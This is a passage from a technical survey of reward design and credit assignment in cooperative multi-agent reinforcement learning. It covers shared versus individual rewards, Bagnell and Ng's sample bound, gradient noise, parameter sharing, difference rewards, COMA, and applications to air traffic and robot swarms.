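### When the helper earns nothing

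Agents can also fail the group even when they have no incentive to do harm. Le and Ta demonstrated this by changing which agents are rewarded in level-based foraging, a game in which every agent and every piece of food has a level. A group can collect a piece of food if the agents' levels add up to at least the food's level. Ordinarily, each participant receives a reward in proportion to its level. In the modified version, only the highest-level participant gets a reward, a fixed rule settles ties, and collecting any piece of food takes at least two agents.

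The group needs the same behaviour in the ordinary and winner-takes-all versions, and the change doesn't affect a shared reward. In the three ordinary scenarios, with three or four agents, individual rewards consistently did better than shared ones. On a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and four pieces of food, every method that used a shared reward did poorly because rewards came rarely. In the winner-takes-all version, individual rewards failed in two of three scenarios.

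Both failures involved two agents. If one agent always loses the comparison, it earns nothing whether or not it helps, so it has no reason to learn to help, and its partner can't collect anything alone. This agent is slightly better off than agent A, which has to give up an item, but its indifference was enough to stop the group from learning. Individual rewards did better in the third scenario, which had three agents.

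Over all six scenarios, Le and Ta report an interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the runs. For a learning algorithm with a separate critic for each agent, it was 0.66 with individual rewards and 0.68 with shared ones. With a centralised critic, the figures were 0.58 and 0.77. Although the first two figures are close, individual rewards did much better in some scenarios and much worse in others, and a different selection of scenarios would have produced a different winner.

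Le and Ta also tested SMAClite, an open-source version of the StarCraft benchmark, where they rewarded each unit for the damage it caused and gave a large reward for a kill. They warn that this can encourage agents to "steal" kills from one another. In a battle of 25 marines against 30, the shared reward did better than individual rewards when both used a centralised critic, but the order was reversed in another scenario, corridor. Learning was unstable in these runs, which they attribute to poorly tuned settings.

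### Seven reward schemes in one game

Ševčík's *Reward Design Selects Coordination Regimes in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* isolates the effect of rewards, which the Neural MMO competitions could not do. Ševčík kept the algorithm, its settings and the game fixed and varied only the rewards. In the game, a modified version of *Knights, Archers and Zombies*, two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen. An episode ends when all four are dead, when a zombie gets past them, or after 900 steps. In early trials the archers made most of the kills, so Ševčík added zombies with shields that only knights can break, which gave the archers a reason to keep the knights alive.

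All seven schemes reward kills, from 1 for an ordinary zombie to 3 for a boss. Ševčík trained agents five times under each scheme, for about 328 million frames per run, and measured how many steps the team lasted. The last column comes from separate training runs in which archers could break shields too.

| Scheme | Change to the kill rewards | Steps survived (± standard deviation) | Steps if archers can break shields |
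|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Small reward per step for each living agent, larger when more are alive; −2 for survivors when a teammate dies | 701 ± 6 | 573 |
| Shared Reward | Agents that attack in the same step split half of each kill reward | 609 ± 64 | 668 |
| Coalition | Nearby allies split an extra 70% of the kill reward | 583 ± 23 | 634 |
| Baseline | None | 556 ± 28 | 572 |
| Egalitarian | Penalty for unequal experience points; bonus when the weakest agent gets a kill | 553 ± 32 | 552 |
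| Zero-Sum | 20% bonus for the killer, paid for by the others | 534 ± 81 | 540 |
| Territorial | Bonus for kills in the agent's own half of the map; penalty for leaving it | 432 ± 63 | 525 |

Survival won clearly under the original rules, and its rewards were the closest to what Ševčík measured. Its knights stayed in front, its archers fired from behind, and the team fought selectively. It depended heavily on the knights. Removing one shortened episodes by 451 steps, compared with 37 for an archer. Once archers could break shields, protecting the knights mattered less and Survival fell to the level of the baseline.

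The Egalitarian and Territorial rewards each had a sensible-sounding goal and partly achieved it. Egalitarian produced the most equal distribution of experience points, but also the lowest survival rate for archers. Territorial rewarded knights for staying in one half of the map, but shielded zombies appeared in both halves, so the knights had to choose between their bonus and the defence. Territorial improved the most when the shield rule was relaxed.

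The Zero-Sum result is more surprising, because rewarding agents at their teammates' expense barely changed performance, and even the baseline team coordinated. Ševčík attributes this to the game, which already makes the agents depend on each other through the shields and an ending that affects everyone. The differences in the middle of the table are also small compared with the spread between runs. Shared Reward's lead over the baseline, for example, is smaller than its own standard deviation.

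None of the seven schemes is a shared reward as defined earlier, because even the one called Shared Reward pools only half of the reward for each kill. An idle agent gets nothing from the pool, which discourages free-riding, but an agent that swings at empty air gets as much from it as one that wounded the zombie. The comparison covers only four agents in one game, and Ševčík leaves open whether the patterns would hold in larger teams. The ranking also depended on what the agents could see. With the whole map visible, agents lasted 666 steps under Shared Reward and 584 under Survival.

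### When individual rewards are enough

Individual rewards are faster to learn from, and they can also work better in large groups. In one of Le and Ta's tests, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Most agents lost reward only for their own distance to the nearest landmark, while a single "hub" agent lost reward for every landmark left uncovered. Shared rewards worked well for small groups but worse as the group grew, whereas individual rewards held up better. The test somewhat favoured individual rewards, because Le and Ta had added random noise to each agent's reward, and a shared reward adds up all of that noise.

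Whether individual rewards are also safe depends on how well they agree with the group objective. A designer can check this by changing one agent's policy while holding all the others fixed. If every such change raises both the agent's own return and the group's score, lowers both, or leaves both unchanged, the agent can pursue its own reward without harming the group. Agent A fails this test because picking up its item raises its own reward but lowers the group's total. The unrewarded helper in winner-takes-all foraging also fails, because its help affects the group's score but not its own reward.

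Rewards that pass the test don't always lead agents to the best joint plan. The Stag Hunt passes because a hunter's own reward and the group's rise or fall together when that hunter gives up on the stag. Both fall if the partner is still hunting it, and both rise if the partner isn't. Two hunters can still settle on hares, because they would have to switch to the stag at the same time to do better.

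With hundreds of agents, nobody can try every change of policy, but a designer can record the group's score alongside the individual rewards during training. If agents keep getting better at earning their own rewards while the group's score falls, the individual rewards conflict with the group's objective. In Neural MMO, average lifetimes fell in this way when agents learned to fight.

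## Why one shared reward teaches a large group slowly

A shared reward removes any conflict between an agent's interest and the group's, but each agent must then work out its own effect on a number that all the others also influence. Bagnell and Ng proved that any algorithm learning from the shared reward alone needs a minimum amount of experience, which grows with the size of the group. They also showed that an algorithm that sees individual rewards as well can need far less.

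### A game with one right answer per agent

The proof uses a simple game. Each of n agents picks one of two actions, only one of which is right for that agent. The right action can differ between agents, and nobody knows it in advance. The game lasts one step, and the group's reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. If 400 agents receive a reward of 0.55, then 220 of them chose correctly, but the reward doesn't show which ones.

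If each agent saw its own reward, one trial would be enough, because every agent that got 1 would keep its action and every agent that got 0 would switch.

If the reward is only the fraction of agents that were right, it can take n + 1 values in each trial, from nobody right to everybody right. If the learning algorithm is deterministic, the rewards so far determine what it tries next, and the rewards from all m trials determine its final policy. There are at most (n + 1)ᵐ sequences of m rewards, so the algorithm can end up with at most that many different policies.

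Few policies are any good. If a coin flip decides each agent's right action, a fixed policy gets about half of them right on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, puts the chance of getting at least 90% right at no more than e^(−0.32n). For 400 agents, that is less than one in 10⁵⁵. The chance that any of the algorithm's possible policies is that good is at most (n + 1)ᵐ times as large. This chance stays below a quarter unless

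m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

where log is the natural logarithm. With fewer trials, there must be some set of right answers for which the algorithm falls at least 5% short of the best reward. Randomised algorithms don't escape, because each one is a random mixture of deterministic ones.

The formula gives about 21 trials for 400 agents and about 2,800 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng illustrate their result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, and suggest that learning might take on the order of 100,000 days, or 274 years. That figure leaves out the logarithm in their bound. With the logarithm included, the bound is about seven and a half years. A learner would need 100,000 days if it changed one light a day and checked whether the city's total went up or down.

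Changing many agents at once can do better than that. The game is a two-colour version of Mastermind in which the codebreaker hears only how many positions are right, as *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) points out. Erdős and Rényi solved it in the 1960s, as Doerr and Winzen recount in *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012). For large n, about 2n/log₂ n random guesses are necessary and sufficient to identify every right answer. For 100,000 agents that is roughly 12,000 trials, about four times Bagnell and Ng's minimum, which grows at the same rate.

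However, someone must then search for the one set of answers that fits all the totals. Scarlett and Cevher (2017), in *Phase Transitions in the Pooled Data Problem*, study a closely related counting problem and note that a known practical algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to n. They also show that if the totals contain random noise about as large as their natural spread, the minimum number of trials rises from the order of n/log n to at least the order of n log n. For 100,000 agents, these two expressions differ by a factor of about 130. Large groups will often have this much noise, because when every agent's result is slightly random, the randomness in the total grows with the group.

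### Individual rewards as data

Bagnell and Ng's positive result covers a wider class of problems, in which the agents form a network and have states that change over time. Each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours. The algorithm receives every agent's individual reward, and the group's reward is the average of these. The algorithm first explores, for example by having every agent act at random. From the data it estimates how each agent's state changes and what reward the agent gets in each local situation. It then computes the policy that would be best for the whole group if those estimates were correct.

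The number of trials needed to make all the estimates accurate grows only as log n, where n is the number of agents. Each estimate concerns one small neighbourhood, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how many agents there are elsewhere. A larger group has more estimates that could be wrong, but the chance of a large error in any one of them falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials are enough to keep them all accurate in a much larger group.

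The theorem requires the algorithm to know which agents influence which and to explore every local situation often enough, which becomes exponentially harder as neighbourhoods grow. Bagnell and Ng also acknowledge that computing the final policy is a heavy calculation. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) later presented a method that considers only agents within a chosen number of links. Its approximation error shrinks exponentially as that neighbourhood widens, and the computation it needs depends on the size of the neighbourhood rather than the size of the network.

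The algorithm in the theorem uses individual rewards as data, but its objective is still the group's reward. In the earlier door example, it could learn from B's and C's rewards that they collect items when A holds the door. It would then have A hold the door, even though A's own reward is zero.

Bagnell and Ng first tested the value of individual rewards on a noisy version of their game, with up to 400 agents. Each agent earned 1 with probability 0.8 for the right action and 0.2 for the wrong one. One algorithm received only the shared reward and used least squares to estimate each agent's part in it. Another received every individual reward, which gave it a clear advantage in a test with 200 agents. A gradient method that used the shared reward did significantly worse than both.

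An individual reward points to the right action four times out of five, so after nine trials an agent that follows the majority of its rewards is right 98% of the time, whether the group has four agents or 400. With a shared reward, least squares for a group of 400 has 400 unknowns and no unique solution until there are at least 400 trials.

Bagnell and Ng's other experiment used a ring of computers that fail at random, and more often when a neighbour has failed. The agents, trained with REINFORCE, decide which computers to reboot, and the group's reward is higher when more computers are running. With the shared reward, learning slowed as the group grew, consistent with an earlier finding that the number of samples needed grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. When each agent learned only from rewards in its own neighbourhood, the agents needed about the same number of samples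 at every group size, up to more than 100 agents.

They warn, however, that learning from local rewards in this way may miss the cooperative optimum. Here each agent maximised its neighbourhood's reward, so it had no incentive to account for effects further round the ring.

### The noise in a policy gradient

The counting argument gives the minimum amount of data an ideal algorithm would need. Most systems with neural networks use policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which need much more. In one common version, an agent makes the action it took more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference.

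Take the same game, with the number of right answers as the reward, and let every agent start by choosing at random. An agent's own choice moves the total half a point above or below average. Each of the other n − 1 agents also moves it by half a point, and together they typically move it by √(n − 1)/2. Their choices are unrelated to this agent's, so their effect on its update averages out to zero over many trials, but in a single trial it can be large. The ratio of signal to noise in one update is therefore

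(1/2) ÷ (√(n − 1)/2) = 1/√(n − 1)

With 401 agents, the signal-to-noise ratio is one twentieth, and a single update moves an agent's policy in the right direction only about 52% of the time. Averaging over m trials multiplies the ratio by √m, so with n agents it takes n − 1 trials for the signal to equal the noise.

| Agents | Minimum trials to solve the game, for any algorithm | Trials for one gradient update with signal equal to noise |
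|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7 | 99 |
| 400 | about 21 | 399 |
| 10,000 | about 350 | 9,999 |
| 100,000 | about 2,800 | 99,999 |

The last column covers a single update, and training usually takes many updates. A fast simulator could easily run 2,800 trials, so in practice the noise in the gradient is a more serious problem than the theoretical minimum.

Treating the whole group as one learner doesn't remove this noise. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) shows that the joint learner's update is the agents' separate updates placed side by side.

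Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a more general result. A critic can judge an agent's action together with what all the others actually did, or by its value averaged over what they might have done. Kuba and colleagues showed that using the others' actual actions adds a variance of at most

(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where ε is the most that one agent's choice of action can change the expected return, compared with that agent's average choice, and B limits how sensitive the agent's policy is to its parameters. This is an upper limit, so the variance doesn't have to grow this fast, for instance when most agents have little effect. The extra noise comes from the other agents' exploration, meaning that they keep varying their actions in order to learn. A critic that averages over their actions would avoid it, but the proof assumes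 that the critics are exact. A real critic has to learn those averages from the same noisy returns.

Yang and Liu (2026) measured the growth directly in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their test game, each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources, and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance of an agent's gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, growing slightly faster than the number of agents.

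Yang and Liu also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. With two agents, two standard methods, MAPPO and IPPO, did about as well as Yang and Liu's method. With ten agents, the standard methods reached rewards of about −29 at best, against −9.7 for Yang and Liu's, even though they trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Yang and Liu's method adds a term to each agent's update, based on an engineering model of good server loads. In the congestion game, the variance of this term levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards. On the server task, Yang and Liu used the method to train up to 1,500 agents.

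The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the model also contains knowledge about the task that MAPPO and IPPO lacked. The method also replaces hand-designed rewards with a hand-designed model, which somebody has to derive and check for each new system. Other remedies change the reward itself. Difference rewards subtract from the group's score the score it would have had without the agent, and a bound by Le and Ta depends on which agents affect which others.

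### When agents share a policy

Bagnell and Ng's game is a worst case because every agent has its own right answer, and knowing one agent's answer doesn't help to predict another's. The algorithm has to learn n separate answers from totals that each reveal very little. In most large groups, the agents' right answers are more closely related than this.

Suppose the 100,000 traffic lights stand at ten kinds of junction, and the right setting for each light depends only on its kind of junction. A single network that receives the kind of junction as input then has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies, compared with 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ for separate lights. A learner can find the best policy in 11 trials by trying one policy and then switching the setting for one kind of junction at a time. It would still take 11 trials with a million lights. The proof no longer gives a minimum that grows with n, because the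 learner only has to distinguish 1,024 policies.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks. In its analysis, the amount of data needed depends on the size of the policy class, and parameters that several agents share count only once towards that size.

Parameter sharing also makes the gradient less noisy. Suppose all n agents have the same right action and share one policy, so their updates are added together. The signal is n times as large as in one agent's update, but the noise is only about √(2n) times as large, because much of it cancels out between agents. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about 0.7 at any group size, instead of falling as the group grows. Noisy individual rewards would still do better, because their ratio would rise with the number of agents.

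*Local Communication Protocols for Learning Complex Swarm Behaviors with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains swarms in which all agents use one policy and receive the same global reward. Its algorithm treats their experience as if it came from a single agent. In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied identical agents that affect one another only through the overall distribution of their states and actions. They proved that the amount of data their algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of agents, n, and that its approximation error shrinks as 1/√n.

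The minimum also applies only to learning from rewards, which are the only source of information in Bagnell and Ng's game. A traffic light that counts the cars waiting at its own junction has evidence about its setting that doesn't come from the city-wide total. The algorithm would still have to learn that shorter queues go with a higher total, but it could learn this once for all the lights.

### Rare rewards and different roles

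Parameter sharing helps most when a policy change affects many agents at once. Only agent A ever chooses between holding the door and picking up an item, so with 200 other agents, comparing the two actions still takes roughly 180 episodes of each. If there were a door for every three agents, the shared network would be trained on data from all the doors in every episode.

Bagnell and Ng's game also rewards partial success. If the group instead earned a reward only when every agent was right, twenty agents acting at random would succeed about once in a million trials and learn nothing from the rest. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game with two actions per agent, in which the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the updates also falls, but more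 slowly than the signal. Sharing a network doesn't solve this problem if each agent still explores independently, because they all have to choose the right actions by chance in the same trial.

Some tasks also require agents to act differently even though they observe the same thing. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which each agent chooses 0 or 1. The group gets a reward of 1 only if all the agents in a fixed half choose one number and all the others choose the opposite. With separate policies, the group can succeed every time. With one shared policy and no way to tell the agents apart, the best they can do is choose at random, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ for n agents, or about 0.2% for ten.

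Giving each agent an identifying number as an extra input removes this obstacle. Terry, Grammel and colleagues proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a shared network with this input can converge to optimal policies. But if the network can learn a different behaviour for every number, its class of policies again grows with the group. In Bagnell and Ng's game, it would have to learn n separate answers, so the original minimum would apply.

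In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found that sharing parameters among all agents can speed up learning or harm it, depending on the environment. As a compromise, their method automatically sorts agents into groups by their abilities and goals, and agents share parameters only within their group. If a thousand agents fall into five groups, the algorithm learns five policies.

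## Rewarding each agent for its contribution to the group

In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center looked for a way to calculate each agent's reward from the group objective instead of designing it by hand. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), engineers usually build large distributed systems by modelling the whole system in detail, then tuning the interactions between its parts by hand until the parts cooperate. This takes a lot of work and often produces fragile systems. Wolpert and Tumer wanted each part to learn by reinforcement instead, with "little to no hand-tailoring". To do this, they had to find individual rewards that would lead agents to a high group score, G, when each agent maximised only its own reward.

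### Aligned, and clear enough to learn from

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, wanted rewards with two properties. The first is that they are *factored*, meaning that if only one agent changes its behaviour, its reward rises exactly when G rises. A shared reward is always factored because every agent's reward is G itself, but agent A's individual reward for picking up its item is not.

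The *learnability* of an agent's reward is how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own behaviour, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. In a large group, a shared reward has low learnability because it depends mostly on what the other agents do, which is also why it gives a noisy gradient.

When individual rewards add up to G, any change that benefits every agent also benefits the group. But this guarantee doesn't cover changes that benefit one agent at the others' expense, and an agent that learns from its own reward will find those too.

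### Subtracting the score without the agent

The *difference reward* is factored and usually far more learnable than G. For agent *i* it is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where z is what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ is what everyone except *i* did, and cᵢ is a fixed default action that takes the place of *i*'s own. If the default is to do nothing, the second term is the score the group would have had without the agent. Wolpert and colleagues called this the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

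Suppose agent *i* switches from action *a* to action *b* while the others carry on as before. The second term doesn't contain *i*'s action, so it stays the same, and

Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

The agent's reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the group's score.

In the door example, if the default is that agent A is absent, and B and C walk through whenever they can, then nobody on that side collects anything without A. A therefore gets 4 − 0 = 4 for holding the door and 1 − 0 = 1 for picking up its item. The 200 other agents, out of A's sight, collect the same items with or without A, so their items cancel out in the subtraction. A can learn that holding the door is better from one episode of each action, compared with roughly 180 under a shared reward.

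When A holds the door, B and C each have a difference reward of 2, because either would still collect two items without the other. The three rewards add up to 8, although the group collected only four items. Difference rewards don't need to add up to the group's score, because the algorithm uses each one only to train one agent. Value factorisation methods, by contrast, learn to divide the group's score among the agents.

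The second term must exclude everything that A affects. If the designer removed A from the record but left B's and C's four items in it, A would get 4 − 4 = 0 for holding the door and 1 for picking up an item, the same as its individual reward. Wolpert and colleagues therefore define an agent's *effect set* as everything that its behaviour influences, including what happens to other agents later, and reset all of that to fixed values. They then evaluate G on the edited record instead of replaying the episode without the agent, which would require knowing how the others would have reacted. However, the designer still has to know that the door matters to B and C.

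Difference rewards can still leave both hunters in the Stag Hunt chasing hares, because the guarantee covers only one agent changing at a time.

### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested their rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. B. Arthur introduced in 1994. Each week, every agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x guests is worth x·exp(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six guests and low when the bar is quiet or crowded. G is the sum of these values over all seven nights.

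| Guests on a night | Value of the night | Equal share for each guest | Contribution of the last guest to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.37 | +0.03 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

A night is worth 2.01 with nine guests and 1.89 with ten. If the guests divide the value equally, the tenth gets +0.19 even though its arrival lowers the total by 0.12. With a difference reward, it gets −0.12 instead. An agent can calculate this reward from the attendance on its own night alone, because the other six nights cancel.

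The experiment had 168 agents, four times as many as the bar can hold in a week at six guests a night. Each agent kept a running estimate of its reward for each night and favoured the nights with the highest estimates. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards with the same learning settings and averaged the results over 50 runs.

The agents reached the best possible score with both difference rewards and the shared reward, but the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In an easier version where only one night counted, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as difference rewards. Equal shares gave very poor scores that got worse as the agents learned, even though the shares always added up to G.

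After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, agents with equal shares had spread themselves evenly over the week, overcrowding every night, and scored 3.25. Agents with the shared reward scored 6.01. Those with difference rewards scored 13.05, with six guests on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. Those 132 guests have a bad night, but none of them could raise the total by moving, since a seventh guest on one of the other nights would lower it by 0.03. The group score measures total value regardless of how evenly the guests enjoy it.

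Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 21 to 420 in the version where one night counted. The shared reward worked well for small groups and worse for larger ones, while group size had little effect on agents with difference rewards.

### Which default action to subtract

Any fixed default action keeps the rewards factored, but some defaults leave more noise in them than others. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, derived a reward that, under some approximations, has the least noise of this kind. Instead of the score under one default action, it subtracts the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely its policy πᵢ is to take them:

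Aᵢ = G(z) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) G(z₋ᵢ, a)

They called this the *aristocrat utility*. If agent A holds the door half the time, the average is 2.5, so A gets +1.5 for holding and −1.5 for picking up. The gap between the two actions is still 3, but a positive reward now means the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour.

The aristocrat utility is circular because it depends on the agent's policy, which changes in response to the reward. Each change leaves the reward out of date. Wolpert and Tumer avoided this by using a fixed "average action" as the default. In the bar problem, this means attending one-seventh of every night, which is not an action any agent can take.

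*Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* compares the average action with two other defaults, staying at home and attending every night, in runs where each of 60 agents had to pick between one and six nights a week. The average action did well in every version. As the number of nights increased, staying at home did slightly worse, while the shared reward fell off much more sharply. Attending every night did badly when agents picked only a few nights, but caught up with the average action at six, where the two defaults are almost the same. A poor default can therefore lose much of the advantage, even though it leaves the rewards perfectly aligned.

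### Air traffic and the cost of counterfactuals

Tumer and Adrian Agogino applied difference rewards to a more realistic problem, managing air traffic in FACET, a simulator of American airspace that NASA built and that aviation authorities and companies use. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007), the agents are "fixes", the points on the map that flight plans pass through. With more than 40,000 flights a day, making each aircraft an agent would have created a huge number of agents with too little experience each. Each agent sets how far apart aircraft must be as they approach its fix. Wider spacing relieves congestion further on but delays the aircraft behind.

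The group score is

G = −((1 − α)B + αC)

where B is a penalty for delay, C is a penalty for congestion, and α sets the balance between them. The congestion penalty grows exponentially once the number of aircraft in a sector exceeds its official capacity.

With 300 aircraft and 20 to 50 agents, difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with a shared reward, and by up to 67% compared with trying random policies and keeping the best, which Tumer and Agogino describe as a current industry approach. In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow* (2008), they report reductions of up to 80% compared with the shared reward, using 40 agents and 300 aircraft. There they also tested agents that rerouted aircraft or delayed them on the ground by zero, two or four hours. The shared reward did particularly badly with ground delays. If every agent orders the same delay, the congestion just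 arrives later, so the best choice for one agent depends heavily on what the others choose.

If the designer can't look inside the simulator, these gains require an extra simulation for each agent's counterfactual score, so a group of n agents needs n + 1 simulations per learning step. In Bagnell and Ng's game with one right answer per agent, exact difference rewards could reveal every answer in a single step, but that step would take n + 1 evaluations of the score, about as many as finding the answers by changing one agent at a time.

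Tumer and Agogino measured what this cost meant for 20 agents and two congested areas. A score closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Simulations | Learning steps | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
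| Best of random policies | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With the same number of simulations, exact difference rewards beat the shared reward, even though agents trained on them took only a twenty-first as many learning steps. Estimated difference rewards did better than both, and came close to what exact ones achieved with about twenty times as many simulations.

To make the estimate, Tumer and Agogino used the fact that only part of G is slow to compute. FACET takes seconds to work out how many aircraft are in each sector, but turning those counts into penalties takes microseconds. Each agent kept a table of the average counts that followed each of its actions. It took the actual counts, subtracted the average for the action it had chosen, added its overall average and put the result into the penalty formula. Early in training, these averages were inaccurate, and the estimated rewards worked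 no better than the shared one.

### Learning the group score

A designer who has no formula for G can train a model to predict it. Proper and Tumer (2012), in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, trained neural networks on 10,000 randomly generated examples of air traffic. They used the networks' predictions to calculate each agent's difference reward, with no extra spacing as the default action. They scaled this up to 395 agents, 400 airports and 14,295 flights, where the difference reward did far better than a shared reward. A local reward, based only on what each agent could see, did very badly because it gave agents no reason to coordinate.

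Proper and Tumer made the learning problem much easier by training separate networks for the delay and the congestion at each airport, and by giving each network only the actions of the fixes around that airport. They could do this because they had each airport's own penalties as training data. A model that had to learn the effects of 395 unrelated agents from a single total would run into the sample limit that Bagnell and Ng proved.

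Curran, Agogino and Tumer (2013), in *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, made each aircraft an agent, with 35,844 of them in a 14-hour period. Each learned how long to wait on the ground, from 0 to 10 minutes. A simple scheduler then added further delays wherever a sector would have exceeded its capacity. This removed all congestion, so the group score was total delay. Calculating one aircraft's contribution meant rescheduling all the others, which was too slow, so Curran and colleagues sorted the aircraft into groups that flew through similar sectors and calculated each contribution within its group, which was up to 1,000 times faster.

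The result was up to 30% better than with the scheduler alone. The groups overlapped, and an aircraft's reward left out its effects on other groups, so fewer, larger groups worked best, though they took longer. The number of agents is impressive for this kind of reward, but the 30% is a comparison with the scheduler, so it doesn't show how much worse a shared reward would have done.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

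In the air-traffic studies, an agent makes a choice and soon sees the result. In a longer task, its action may affect the group's reward many steps later. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which applies the same subtraction to the group's expected return. A centralised critic learns Q(s, z), the return to expect when the agents take the joint action z in state s. COMA then trains agent *i* on

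Q(s, z) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) Q(s, (z₋ᵢ, a))

This is the aristocrat utility with a learned Q in place of G. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) also traces COMA to the aristocrat utility. The critic can score actions the agent never took, so COMA needs no extra simulations or hand-picked default action. Amato explains that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent chose, so it reduces noise without biasing the gradient.

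On a StarCraft benchmark where each unit acts on its own observations, COMA learned faster than other multi-agent actor-critic methods and ended with better results. Its best runs were competitive with the best central controllers. The paper leaves larger groups to future work, because with many agents centralised critics are harder to train and exploration is harder to coordinate.

In the game with one right answer per agent, a perfect critic would remove all the noise from the other agents. If the return is the number of right answers and agents choose at random, each agent's learning signal would be +½ for a right action and −½ for a wrong one. In practice, the critic has to be learned from the shared totals, so COMA only moves the credit assignment problem into the critic.

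### Counting agents instead of tracking each one

In many large groups, it matters how many agents do something but not which ones. For example, a night at the bar is worth the same whoever the ten guests are, so all ten make the same contribution. In *Credit Assignment for Collective Multiagent RL with Global Rewards*, Nguyen, Kumar and Lau (2018) used this to develop difference rewards for large populations whose group reward does not split into individual parts. Their methods found significantly better solutions than earlier methods for taxi fleets and for patrolling. A NIPS reviewer (2018) considered the advance real but specialised, since it seemed to need many agents, each able to observe how many others were nearby.

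In *Learning and Exploiting Shaped Reward Models for Large Scale Multiagent RL*, Singh, Kumar and Lau (2021) argue that crediting an agent with its effect on the whole future return, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is often harder than crediting it with its effect on the next reward. They train a network to predict the group's reward r from a table of counts, where n(s, a) is the number of agents in situation s taking action a. The table's size does not depend on the number of agents.

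When the group is large, removing one agent barely changes the table, so the slope of the network's prediction gives the agent's contribution. With M agents in all, and each count divided by M, the difference reward for any agent in situation s that takes action a is approximately

D(s, a) ≈ (1/M) × (∂r/∂n(s, a) − ∂r/∂n(default))

The algorithm needs one such value per combination of situation and action, instead of one counterfactual per agent. The approximation can be close. In the bar example, the slope of x·exp(−x/6) at ten guests is −0.126, while the tenth guest's exact contribution is −0.119.

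Singh and colleagues controlled the speed of 20 to 100 simulated aircraft. With 20 aircraft, most methods did about equally well, but with more aircraft, theirs did best. Training on the shared reward made no progress. They also trained on 20 days of real traffic around Heathrow and tested on ten other days, and their method beat the historical record and the competing methods.

In another task, agents had to move to landmarks. With three agents, two standard methods did better than the count-based method, probably because the slope is a poor approximation in such a small group. With 20 agents, the count-based method matched the best alternative, a mean-field method, and reached that level in about 1,000 episodes instead of 3,000. Singh and colleagues tested at most 100 agents, so the evidence for larger populations comes mostly from the mathematics.

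### Robots that can only measure time

All these methods calculate rewards with information about the whole group. Gal Kaminka and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University have tried to do without this information in swarms of simple robots that learn while they work. The robots search an area for items and bring them back to a base, and the group score is the number of items they collect. No robot has access to that score, but each has a clock, so it can measure how long it spends avoiding a collision and how long it then works until the next one.

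*Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) shows mathematically that a swarm collects more items when its robots spend less total time avoiding collisions. An earlier reward had each robot minimise its own avoidance time. Kaminka and Douchan found that robots often did this in ways that hindered the others, and the swarm did worse. They corrected this by giving each robot a difference reward, which uses an estimate of how the swarm would have done without that robot.

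Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, use a simple version. After each collision, a robot in a swarm of n receives

βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄

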